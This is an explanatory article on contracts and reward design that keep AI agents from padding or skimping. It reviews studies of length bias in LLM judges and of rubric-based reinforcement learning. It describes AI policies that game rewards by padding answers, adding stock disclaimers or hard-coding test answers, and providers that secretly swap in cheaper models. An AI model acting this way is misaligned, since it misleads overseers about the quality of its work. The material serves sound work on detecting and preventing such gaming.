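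Skimping is a particular risk with AI services because the buyer cannot see which model produced an answer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider can cut its costs by secretly using a cheaper model, and cites research that found this hard to detect from the answers alone.

### The same choice in a reward

A developer training a model faces a similar choice, although no reward behaves exactly like its closest contract.

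| What the developer uses | Closest contract term | What it needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Fixed price | A check that covers everything that matters in the result | Shortcuts that pass the check score as well as good work |
| Reward for process | Hourly rate | A grader that can tell useful steps from needless ones | Extra steps raise the score |
| Token or step budget | Ceiling price | A limit close to what the task requires | A high limit leaves room for padding, and a low one cuts off good work |

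A contractor with a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, so it has a reason to be brief. A policy trained only on an outcome reward has no such reason, because the reward doesn't depend on how many tokens it uses. The reward neither encourages nor discourages padding and needless tool calls. Skimping on the work to use fewer tokens also doesn't raise the reward. The danger is that a program that hard-codes the answers to its tests scores the same as one that solves the problem, so training reinforces both.

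A reward for process is most useful when an outcome reward can't distinguish between drafts. If a policy writes eight drafts of a difficult proof and all eight fail the final check, they get the same score, so training has no better draft to favour. Partial credit for sound steps would separate them. To avoid rewarding volume, the grader has to judge what each step contributed, such as whether a search found a figure that the report later used. This is the same surveillance duty, but a developer has to carry it out on thousands of drafts.

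The right budget depends on the model as well as the task. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, measured what share of competition-style mathematics problems several small models answered correctly within a given number of tokens. On their fitted curves, Llama 3.2 3B reaches about 80% accuracy within 1,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, has essentially no correct answers by then, but it reaches 47% at 2,000 tokens and 87% at 5,000. A 1,000-token limit would make the stronger model look useless. However, the models were not working under these shorter limits, and training one to fit a budget might make it answer sooner.

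### Paying the agent a share of the result

Sreenivas and Larson use these curves to study a buyer who delegates a task to an agent that pays for its own computing. The buyer can see the quality of the answer but not the model or the number of tokens behind it. It therefore pays the agent a share of the quality, α, between 0 and 1. With money measured in units of what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the buyer, the payoffs are:

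**agent's profit = α × q − k × x**

**buyer's gain = (1 − α) × q**

Here q is accuracy in percentage points, x is the number of tokens and k is the cost per token. In the formula pay = f + b × effort + c × result, this contract sets f and b to zero and c to α, so padding loses the agent money.

Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off:

q = M × (1 − e^(−s × x))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and s is how quickly it gets there. The agent keeps adding tokens until its share of the next improvement no longer covers the cost of the next token. This gives

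x = (1/s) × ln(α/τ), where τ = k / (M × s)

The quantity τ is the share at which the agent breaks even on the first token. Accuracy at the agent's chosen length is M × (1 − τ/α), so the buyer's gain is (1 − α) × M × (1 − τ/α). If only one model is available, that gain is largest at α = √τ. The best share is therefore higher when tokens are expensive, and lower when the model is more capable or needs fewer tokens to get close to its limit.

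Most agents can choose between models, which changes the answer. Take Llama 3.2 1B, which levels off at 50% accuracy and costs 0.005 per token, and Llama 3.2 3B, which levels off at 82% and costs 0.02. Sreenivas and Larson chose these costs for illustration. They also fitted an initial stretch of tokens that produces no correct answers, 134 for the small model and 177 for the large one, which the agent still has to pay for. With their fitted curves, the model gives these results:

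| Agent's share | Model the agent picks | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Agent's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | 1B | 509 | 43% | 3.4 | 37.2 |
| 0.227 | 1B | 604 | 46% | 7.4 | 35.4 |
| 0.367 | 3B | 592 | 70% | 14.0 | 44.6 |

The first share is √τ for the small model and the second is √τ for the large one. If a buyer offered 0.227 to get the large model, the agent would still use the small one, because it earns 7.4 with the small model and 4.6 with the large one. The agent switches to the large model at a share of about 0.367. That is the buyer's best offer here, since the extra accuracy is worth more than the extra pay. In general, the best share depends on τ for each model and on the share at which the agent switches.

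Sreenivas and Larson checked the switching point with a program that learned its choices by trial and error on real model answers. It switched at 0.409, not far from the predicted 0.367. They also asked three larger language models to make the decisions without giving them the theory. All three chose the better model more often as the share rose, but spent too few tokens.

Even under the best contract in the table, the agent skimps somewhat. An agent that kept the full value of its work would use about 804 tokens per question with the large model and reach 78% accuracy, compared with 592 tokens and 70% at a share of 0.367. Adding a flat fee would not help, because the agent receives it however few tokens it uses. A fixed cost of checking each answer doesn't change the best share, but in this example the buyer should not make the contract if the check costs more than 44.6.

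The model assumes that the buyer can measure accuracy objectively and that both sides agree on what it is worth, which suits mathematics problems better than market reports. It also assumes a business that pays for computing, and training a policy involves no equivalent deduction unless the developer adds a length penalty. If the larger Llama were trained on accuracy minus 0.02 per token, the best length would be the same 804 tokens. If training found the best length in both cases, doubling the penalty would shorten answers to about 657 tokens and lower accuracy from 78% to 74%.

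### Inspecting only when a cheap signal calls for it

Checking every answer is reasonable when checks are cheap, but if they require an expert, their cost can cancel out the buyer's entire gain. Saig and colleagues give an example in which good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer. The buyer can tell good work from worthless work only by inspecting it, which also costs 1. The provider will do good work only if the buyer inspects it and pays at least 1, so the buyer spends at least 2 and gains nothing.

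Their adaptive contract begins with a cheap signal. The contract states in advance which signals will lead to a closer inspection, and what the provider will earn with and without one. In the experiment that paid $0.03 for a long answer, the signal was length, with a threshold of 250 characters. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen incorrectly give the threshold as 250 tokens in their summary.

In a second case, on software repairs, the cheap signal is a pair of test results, which filler cannot improve. Saig and colleagues used the success rates of six OpenAI models on 500 real bug reports to simulate a buyer who wants the strongest model. The buyer first runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. When testing is cheap, the buyer orders the extra tests under the best contract after both of the first two succeed. At higher prices, the buyer orders them after both fail, and at still higher prices,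 never. The switch from successes to failures is partly because two failures are less common. A model that succeeds 65% of the time passes both first tests in 42% of cases and fails both in only 12%, so ordering the extra tests after two failures costs less than a third as much on average. The simulation assumes that test results are independent and that the provider chooses only which model to use.

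Inspecting answers at random can reduce the buyer's costs further. If each inspection costs $1, a buyer could inspect every answer and pay $2 for each good one, or inspect one in a hundred and pay $200 for each good one it finds. The provider's expected pay is the same, but the average cost of inspection falls to one cent per answer. Saig and colleagues show that the buyer can always save more by inspecting less often and paying more, until the contract relies on rare payments too large for any real budget. One of their remedies is a rule that an inspection can only lower the payment. A developer doesn't have to fund a reward of 200 points, but rare, very large rewards would make training erratic.

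Adaptive inspection also suits a developer with a cheap automatic check and an expensive judge, provided the judge inspects a random sample of the drafts that pass the check as well as those that fail. Saig and colleagues' provider chooses a model but cannot tailor its answers to the inspection rule, whereas a policy can adapt to the rule because it changes with every update. If only failing drafts went to the judge, a draft that passed the check by a trick would get full marks, and such drafts would become more common.

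## Measure how much length raises a score

Inspecting answers is useful only if the judge grades them on their content, however the developer chooses which ones to inspect. To check this, the developer has to estimate b, the reward for extra words that don't change the result.

To measure the effect of length, the developer can correlate scores with length among answers to the same task, compare writers whose work is equally good but differs in length, and pad answers and score them again. Padding takes the most work but is the most direct, because it changes the length while keeping the useful content fixed. The other two measurements can show that something needs explaining, but they are easy to misread.

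### Correlate scores with length on each task

The developer collects several answers to each task, calculates the correlation between word count and score for each task separately, and takes the median. A correlation of 1 means that longer answers always score higher, and 0 means that there is no such trend. A rank correlation uses only how the answers rank by length and by score, so one very long answer cannot dominate it. Combining answers from different tasks would distort the correlation, because tasks that need long answers may also be ones where most answers score poorly.

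Even within a task, a positive correlation between length and score does not prove that the judge rewards length. Suppose a judge gives the electric-bicycle report one point for each criterion it meets and ignores everything else. One writer needs 100 words to meet a criterion and another needs 200. Each writes three drafts, some of which meet more criteria than others.

| Writer | Criteria met | Words | Score |
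|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| Terse | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Terse | 7 | 700 | 7 |
| Wordy | 3 | 600 | 3 |
| Wordy | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Wordy | 7 | 1,400 | 7 |

In this example b is zero, so the judge gives no credit for length itself. Word count and score still correlate at 0.68 across the six drafts, with a rank correlation of 0.72, because both writers need more words to cover more criteria. More complete drafts are therefore longer and also score higher.

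The same problem can hide a real premium for length. If the longer drafts were worse, perhaps because their writers had added background instead of checking figures, the premium could offset their lower quality and leave the correlation between length and score near zero.

Studies of deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports, have found correlations between length and score that range from moderate to almost none. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial agents on 101 tasks, using 2,593 criteria written by human experts. A judge model marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The correlation was about 0.24 to 0.28 for the agents from Google and OpenAI, and lower for Perplexity's, which wrote the shortest reports. At a correlation of 0.28, length accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores.

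Sharma and colleagues think the main reason is that longer reports contain more information and so meet more criteria. But they concede that a judge might also be too generous to long reports on individual criteria, and that separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varied length while holding the information constant. Each correlation also reflects differences between tasks, because it compares one agent's reports on different tasks.

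*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between length and score in 800 reports that 16 systems wrote on 50 tasks. A judge model scored each report from 1 to 10 on a fixed list of rubric items, using expert notes on what a good report on that task should contain. The ordinary correlation between length and average score was −0.02, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

Their results for individual tasks are more useful, because each compares 16 reports on the same question. The correlation between length and score was between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 tasks, above 0.2 on ten and below −0.2 on four. If length and score were unrelated, about eleven tasks would be above 0.2 by chance, so the ten correlations above 0.2 are not evidence that the judge rewarded length on those tasks.

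We would expect these figures from a judge that ignores length, but a judge that favors longer reports could also produce them. In the *DEER* experiment, Han and colleagues found that models that reasoned without searching the web scored higher on report quality than deep-research agents. According to Sharma and colleagues, such agents write 10 to 100 times as much as a standard language model. If the agents in *DEER* also wrote the longer reports, extra points for length might have offset some of their weaknesses.

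### Compare writers who differ in length

Comparing the two writers in the invented table correctly shows that length does not raise the score. The wordy writer uses twice as many words but earns the same average score of 5. A developer can make the same comparison between models that habitually write at different lengths, provided independent evidence shows that their work is equally good.

Lin (2026) did this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times each. For most questions, they had a rubric that included the official answer.

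Lin concludes that the judges rewarded answers for the criteria they covered, although the correlations alone suggested a strong preference for length. For every judge, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74. But Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's, at roughly 520 characters against 230, and the two models earned almost the same share of full marks, 0.875 and 0.868. At the highest effort, Luna's shorter answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet 5's. Luna's average also rose from 0.790 to 0.934 as its reasoning effort increased, while its answers stayed about the same length.

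That reading is plausible, but no human marked the answers, so the only evidence that the two models were equally good comes from the judges being tested. If Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse and the judges rewarded their length, the averages could still have been equal. Also, if the longer answers won narrowly on most questions and lost heavily on a few, the median correlation would be high and the averages would still match.

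The finding also may not apply to market reports, which have no official answer. Lin had the judges regrade the answers to twelve of the questions without the official answers or any criteria. Scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, and the judges agreed with one another much less. Length may influence judges more when they have nothing to check an answer against.

A developer can avoid relying on the judge by holding the content constant. For example, two writers receive the same list of checked findings about the bicycle market, and one writes 500 words from it while the other writes 1,000. A person who has not seen the scores then confirms that neither writer added or dropped anything important. If the longer version still scores higher, the difference comes from its wording or its length.

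Asking every system to write the same amount changes the task. *DRBench Pro* (2026) describes a test in which seven models repeated 24 research tasks with a target of 1,200 words. Some models changed places in the ranking, and some wrote more or less than the target. A common target rewards skill at choosing and condensing material, so a model may drop in the ranking because it summarizes poorly, even if its earlier position owed nothing to a bonus for length.

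### Pad answers and score them again

To run a padding test, the developer takes a sample of answers, adds text that contributes nothing to each, and has the judge score both the padded answer and an unchanged copy. The average difference between the two scores estimates the reward for that amount of padding. The unchanged copy matters because a judge often scores the same answer differently the second time.

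*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between length and score and ran a padding test on the same material. Ten agents wrote Chinese financial research reports on 98 tasks. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, scored the reports for completeness from 0 to 100, using detailed checkpoints derived from 3,079 professional reports. Reports twice as long scored an estimated 6.4 points higher with DeepSeek and 4.0 points higher with GPT-6-luna.

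Both judges read the same reports and applied the same checkpoints, so the reports' real completeness cannot fully explain why one slope is steeper than the other. DeepSeek may give long reports too much credit, GPT-6-luna may miss content in them, or the two may use the scale differently.

For the padding test, Wang and colleagues made 30 reports 40% longer by adding either irrelevant text from another kind of research or copies of the report's own paragraphs. The table compares the results with the rise the slopes predict for 40% more text. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

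| Judge | Predicted by the slope | Irrelevant text | Duplicated paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +3.1 | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) |
| GPT-6-luna | +1.9 | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

None of the four estimates is clearly different from zero, so the test found no evidence that this padding raises scores, but it did not rule that out. Three of the four intervals include the rise that the slope predicts, so the judges might have rewarded padding as much as any other text. Only the result for duplicated paragraphs under DeepSeek counts against that. Wang and colleagues accept that a modest reward remains possible.

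DeepSeek scored the unchanged copies 2.5 points lower than it had the first time. Reports with irrelevant text added fell by only 1.4 points, so the better estimate is that the text raised a report's score by 1.1 points. Without the unchanged copies, the text would have appeared to lower the score.

Thirty reports are too few to detect a small premium. They gave intervals of about two points on either side, and narrowing that to half a point would take roughly 500 reports, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A developer who trains on the score needs that precision because even a small b can encourage padding over many comparisons, but a buyer choosing between agents might not.

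### Choose padding that resembles the real thing

A padding test shows only how a judge responds to the kind of padding it uses. Repeated sentences are the easiest kind to produce because a program can append them without understanding the text, so *BabelJudge* (2026) uses them to test judges in several languages. But they are also easy to notice, and a judge that disregards a duplicated paragraph might still reward two fluent pages of unneeded background, such as the history of the electric bicycle.

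*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this sort. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens and explained the simulation software's syntax and the use of other programs, but it spent only a few sentences on orientation, the point of the question. The judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often judges make this mistake. But it does show that the categories of irrelevant and duplicated text don't cover material that is on topic but doesn't help the user.

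On-topic filler does not raise scores with every grader. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports tests of an automated scoring system based on a language model. Restating the scenario in the question, or naming the skill that the question tested, changed the scores by at most 0.01 standard deviations. Certain stock phrases raised them by 0.16. Those phrases may not have been padding, because the paper also describes them as meaningful new information.

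To produce on-topic filler, a tester can ask a model to rewrite an answer at two or three times the length without changing its conclusion, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) did to test reward models for length bias. Someone then has to check whether the rewrite improved the answer, because an added explanation may make it easier to follow and so deserve a higher score.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the longer answer by 20 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12. GPT-4o favored the shorter answer by two pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 by six, which are small margins for 50 pairs. All five models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that judges differ than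 of how any current judge behaves.

Formatting can distort such a test. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and similar markup. Four of the five judges favored the formatted version by 40 to 76 percentage points. A model that expands an answer may also add headings and bullet points, so the tester should keep the format the same to avoid mixing a preference for formatting with a preference for length.

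The test should also show that the judge responds to content, since a judge that gave every report a score of 80 would look free of length bias. One control is to add the same amount of new, relevant material. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) includes this control in a test of an automatic text metric. Irrelevant and repeated text barely changed the metric's scores, while new relevant text raised them substantially.

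Another control is to remove content, but this can mislead. Soumik cut the ends off 25 answers, and each of the five judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. He takes this as a sign that length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. However, the complete answer was also the longer one, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored 100%. The test is informative only about GPT-4o and Claude, because it shows that they don't simply favor short answers.

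The deletion test in *RubricAtlas* avoids this problem by checking which questions lose points. Wang and colleagues removed the passages that answered one analytical question and had the judges score every question again. Under DeepSeek, the average completeness score of the targeted question fell from 0.64 to 0.21. Scores for questions that had lost no text changed by only 0.033, compared with 0.025 when the judge rescored an unchanged report. If the judge's scores depended only on total length, they would have fallen across the whole report.

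### Adjust for length by regression

Developers who already have thousands of scores may prefer to estimate the effect of length statistically and subtract it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Yann Dubois and colleagues, introduced an influential version of this method for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model picks the better of two answers. The correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

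A simplified version adds a length term to the formula that reward models use for preferences:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + β × d))**

Here q is the quality gap between A and B, d is the difference in their lengths, and β is the estimated effect of length. The regression finds the values of q and β that best fit the judge's choices. Setting d to zero gives the length-controlled result. If A and B are equally good but A is 1,000 words longer, and β is 0.5 per thousand words, the judge will prefer A 62% of the time. The correction lowers this to 50%.

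For numerical scores, the regression has this form:

**score = writer + task + β × log(length) + error**

The writer and task terms allow for the fact that some writers are better and some tasks are harder. The logarithm makes each doubling of length count the same, whether from 500 words to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 10,000. The adjusted score is then

**adjusted score = score − β × (log(length) − average log(length))**

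At the *RubricAtlas* estimate for DeepSeek, which is a β of 9.2, a report twice as long as the average would lose 6.4 points.

The weakness of the method is that β includes everything that rises with length, and one of those things is completeness. In the invented table, the judge ignored length. A regression with a separate term for each writer, using plain word counts for simplicity, nevertheless puts β at 0.6 points per hundred words. Subtracting that amount has these effects:

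| Draft | Words | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, 3 criteria | 300 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Terse, 7 criteria | 700 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Wordy, 3 criteria | 600 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Wordy, 7 criteria | 1,400 | 7 | 3.1 |

The wordy writer's most complete draft now scores lower than both the terse writer's thinnest draft and the wordy writer's own thin draft. The original scores contained no length premium, but the correction subtracted one anyway, which also removed the credit for completeness. A buyer might still prefer the terse writer for saving time, but the regression offers no evidence about the value of brevity.

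Adding a separate measure of content to the regression, such as a person's count of the criteria each draft met, would solve the problem. With that count included, β would be zero in this example. The judge's own marks for each criterion would not work as the measure. If the judge accepts a criterion more readily in a long answer, those marks already include some of the length premium, and β would understate it.

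Comparing only answers of similar length avoids the need to estimate β, but it can produce a different ranking. In the *RubricAtlas* experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the longest reports and had the highest average score, and it stayed first under both judges after the regression. But when Wang and colleagues compared only reports on the same task whose lengths were within 20% of each other, GLM-5.3 won 60% of its comparisons and Claude won 52%, a difference too uncertain to rank them. The matched reports may also be atypical, because a wordy agent's report matches a terse agent's only when the first is unusually short or the second unusually long.

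### Read the results together

When the measurements conflict, the padding test should count most because it holds the useful content fixed. A positive correlation is still worth following up, and a comparison of writers can show whether the padding result fits how models actually write.

| Correlation within tasks | Writers of equal quality | Padding test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Longer writer scores higher | Filler raises the score | Padding pays |
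| Near zero or negative | Any result | Filler raises the score | Padding pays, and weaker long answers may be hiding it |
| Any result | Any result | On-topic filler raises the score, but repetition does not | Padding pays if it reads well |
| Positive | No difference | Filler adds almost nothing, within a narrow interval, while new content raises the score | Completeness pays |
| Positive | No difference, or no comparison | The interval includes both zero and a premium large enough to matter | Undecided |
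| Near zero | No difference, or no comparison | No padding test | Undecided |

On this reading, padding raised scores with three of Soumik's five judges. Lin's results suggest that completeness explains the higher scores, but they include no padding test or independent check of quality. *RubricAtlas* doesn't settle whether padding or completeness explains small premiums, and the correlations in *ResearchRubrics* and *DEER* don't settle it for premiums of any size.

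A developer who plans to train on an undecided score should not treat b as zero. The policy may also find kinds of padding that the tester never tried, and answers can grow longer when a rubric supplies the reward. The developer therefore has to repeat the padding test at intervals during training, using fresh answers from the policy and filler modeled on whatever those answers have begun to add.

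## Write grading criteria that do not pay for volume

A judge that gives no credit for filler can still encourage long answers if its rubric is mostly a list of things to include. The incentive then comes from the criteria, so a more accurate judge will not remove it.

### What an answer contains and what it avoids

Presence-based criteria give credit when an answer contains something, such as the names of three sellers or a warning about import rules. Extra text can meet a criterion of this kind that the answer had missed, and it rarely undoes one already met, so on a rubric made only of these criteria, a longer version of an answer almost never scores lower. Absence-based criteria give credit when an answer avoids something, such as false figures or material unrelated to the question, so extra text can lower the score but not raise it. A rubric needs both kinds, because an empty answer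 would meet every absence-based criterion.

An extra claim changes the expected score by

**p × w − e × v**

Here p is the chance that the claim earns credit on a criterion the answer had not yet met, and w is what that criterion is worth. e is the chance that the grader finds the claim wrong or irrelevant, and v is the deduction for that. Suppose that an extra claim in the electric-bicycle report has a 10% chance of earning 2 points and a 20% chance of being marked wrong or irrelevant. With no deduction, the claim adds 0.2 points on average, so the policy can raise its expected score by adding as many such claims as possible. Adding them lowers the expected score only if the deduction is more than 1 point.

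If a pass-or-fail criterion requires an answer to contain no incorrect statements, the answer fails at the first error and further errors add no penalty. Deducting points for each error avoids this. Deducting points based on the share of claims that are wrong would encourage padding, because the policy could lower that share by adding safe, trivial claims.

Vague criteria also reward length. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes "verbosity exploitation", in which a policy writes long answers with little substance to score well on completeness. Shan and Shao attribute this to ambiguous and underspecified criteria, but they present that explanation as their synthesis of earlier work, not an established finding. In the criteria for the bicycle report, "discusses the risks in depth" could become "names the risk most likely to reverse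 the recommendation".

### A model trained on a list of things to include

The fullest evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from the RubricHub collection. They used GRPO, a training method that scores each answer against others to the same question.

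Each run used one of two judges, which were compared with a stronger panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. The panel's scores were not used in training.

Under the weaker judge, much of the apparent progress was judging error. Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the model had newly received credit for. All three panel members rejected 39% of these credits at the start of the medical run and 65% by the end. Under the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, which can earn credit for general, on-topic text. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, inferred claims that the answer never made, or gave credit for the right topic without the right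 claim.

The stronger judge did not stop the answers from growing. In its medical run, the average answer went from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the panel applied the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

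| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible reason is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which reward leaving something out, carried 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified. Over training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

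Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add them to almost any answer. Specific factual statements carried about half the total weight but rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. The untrained model failed most of the criteria that check correctness, meeting 36.2% of them. These criteria are pass-or-fail, so a further error on one it had already failed would not have lowered its score.

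As the answers grew longer, they contained more factual claims and more wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different points in training. The share of presence-based criteria an answer met correlated with its length (0.53) and its number of wrong claims (0.20), but hardly at all with the proportion of its claims that were wrong. The extra errors seem to have come mainly from making more claims, so a penalty on the error rate would have missed them.

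Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. Showing that the balance of criteria caused the growth would require training the same model on rebalanced rubrics, which they leave to later work. They also ran each configuration only once. The comparison without the rubric was not neutral, because its instructions told the judges to rate conciseness and to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That could have increased the disagreement between the two sets of verdicts, although the separate count of claims also found more errors.

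The same trained model showed a milder pattern on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its answers grew 1.7 times longer instead of 2.8, and its overall rating without the rubric fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance, since absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in its rubrics. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance cannot explain why its answers grew less.

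### Score a random part of the rubric

One remedy leaves the criteria as they are and varies which of them count. A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every update. If a tidy opening summary satisfies "well organized" whatever the question, training reinforces the summary on every question that has this criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make such rewards unreliable with the following procedure:

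1. For each question, a program randomly removes a set share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but keeps at least three.
2. The policy writes 16 answers, and the judge grades them all on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable.
3. An answer's reward is the weight of the remaining criteria it meets, divided by their total weight.
4. At the next update, the program draws a new subset.

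Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks, always on the full rubric. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% after about 240 updates and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

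The table gives Claude's average scores, in percent, over updates 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medical: none removed | 30% | 50% | Science: none removed | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The peak scores barely differed, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the largest model's medical score to 27.7%, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

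The medical gains could be chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once, but they ran the 4-billion-parameter model twice on medical questions with 50% dropout. It scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 8-billion-parameter model's science gains of more than 6 points are more convincing.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues' *Block Dropout* removes such criteria together, so the reward disappears 50% of the time. This improved Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the comparisons they report, although an earlier pair of runs showed the opposite result for the comparison with the largest gain.

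Dropout makes individual tricks less reliable, but it doesn't reduce the reward for volume. If 90% of a rubric's weight rewards inclusion, then about 90% of the weight in an average subset does too, and an answer that covers everything does well on any subset.

### Check that the answer contains what it gets credit for

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) address a judging error they call Vacuous Credit, in which a judge gives credit for something the answer leaves out. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

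To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and left the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some of the credit given after the required content was deleted may have been deserved if GPT-5.5 left traces of it behind, but the gap between the two kinds of deletion is small for judges that are supposed to check for that content.

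MetaRubric changes the reward in these steps:

1. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts.
2. The judge also scores how well evidence supports the answer as a whole, and the rubric total cannot exceed that score.
3. The program multiplies the result by (1 + Q) / 2, where Q is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision.
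4. Between stages of training, criteria that the policy often fails gain weight. A model may also reword one unclear criterion, but the new wording stands only if it improves agreement with reference judgments and keeps the original requirement.

The third step can reverse a ranking. A padded answer that scores 0.9 on the rubric with a Q of 0.3 ends up with 0.585, while a concise one that scores 0.7 with a Q of 0.9 ends up with 0.665. The multiplier never falls below one half, so an answer always keeps at least half its rubric score. A drop in concision also doesn't lower the final score as long as relevance or coherence is lower still.

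Another part of the reward still favours including relevant facts. A small model reads the policy's answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts that answer should contain, and each correct choice raises the reward. The policy also trains on pairs of questions that differ in one fact, such as a patient's age, so that a generic answer is less likely to satisfy both rubrics.

On PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, three models scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher when trained with MetaRubric than with ordinary GRPO, but only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than with the best of three other training algorithms. Removing the evidence checks lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.22 points on the hard part of HealthBench and a related model's score by 2.59 points on a dental X-ray benchmark. Every version in these tests kept the multiplier for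 concision, so the results don't show how much it helps. Fan and Yoon also ran each configuration only once.

A developer cannot get the same benefit by copying the finished rubric. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on it, the model scored 9.04 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 8.83 for the untrained model. But developers can easily borrow Fan and Yoon's way of rewording criteria. An answer can earn credit for "considers the patient's location" by mentioning regions, while "asks for the patient's location" describes an action that a judge can look for.

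### Whether people grade the same way

A person who follows a presence-based rubric will reward volume too, because the rubric requires it. Without a rubric, people may also treat effort as a sign of quality, a tendency known as the effort heuristic. The encyclopedia article *Effort heuristic* describes the 2004 experiments by Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt that introduced the idea. Participants judged works that included a poem and paintings, and their opinions of quality sometimes depended on how much effort they believed the work had taken.

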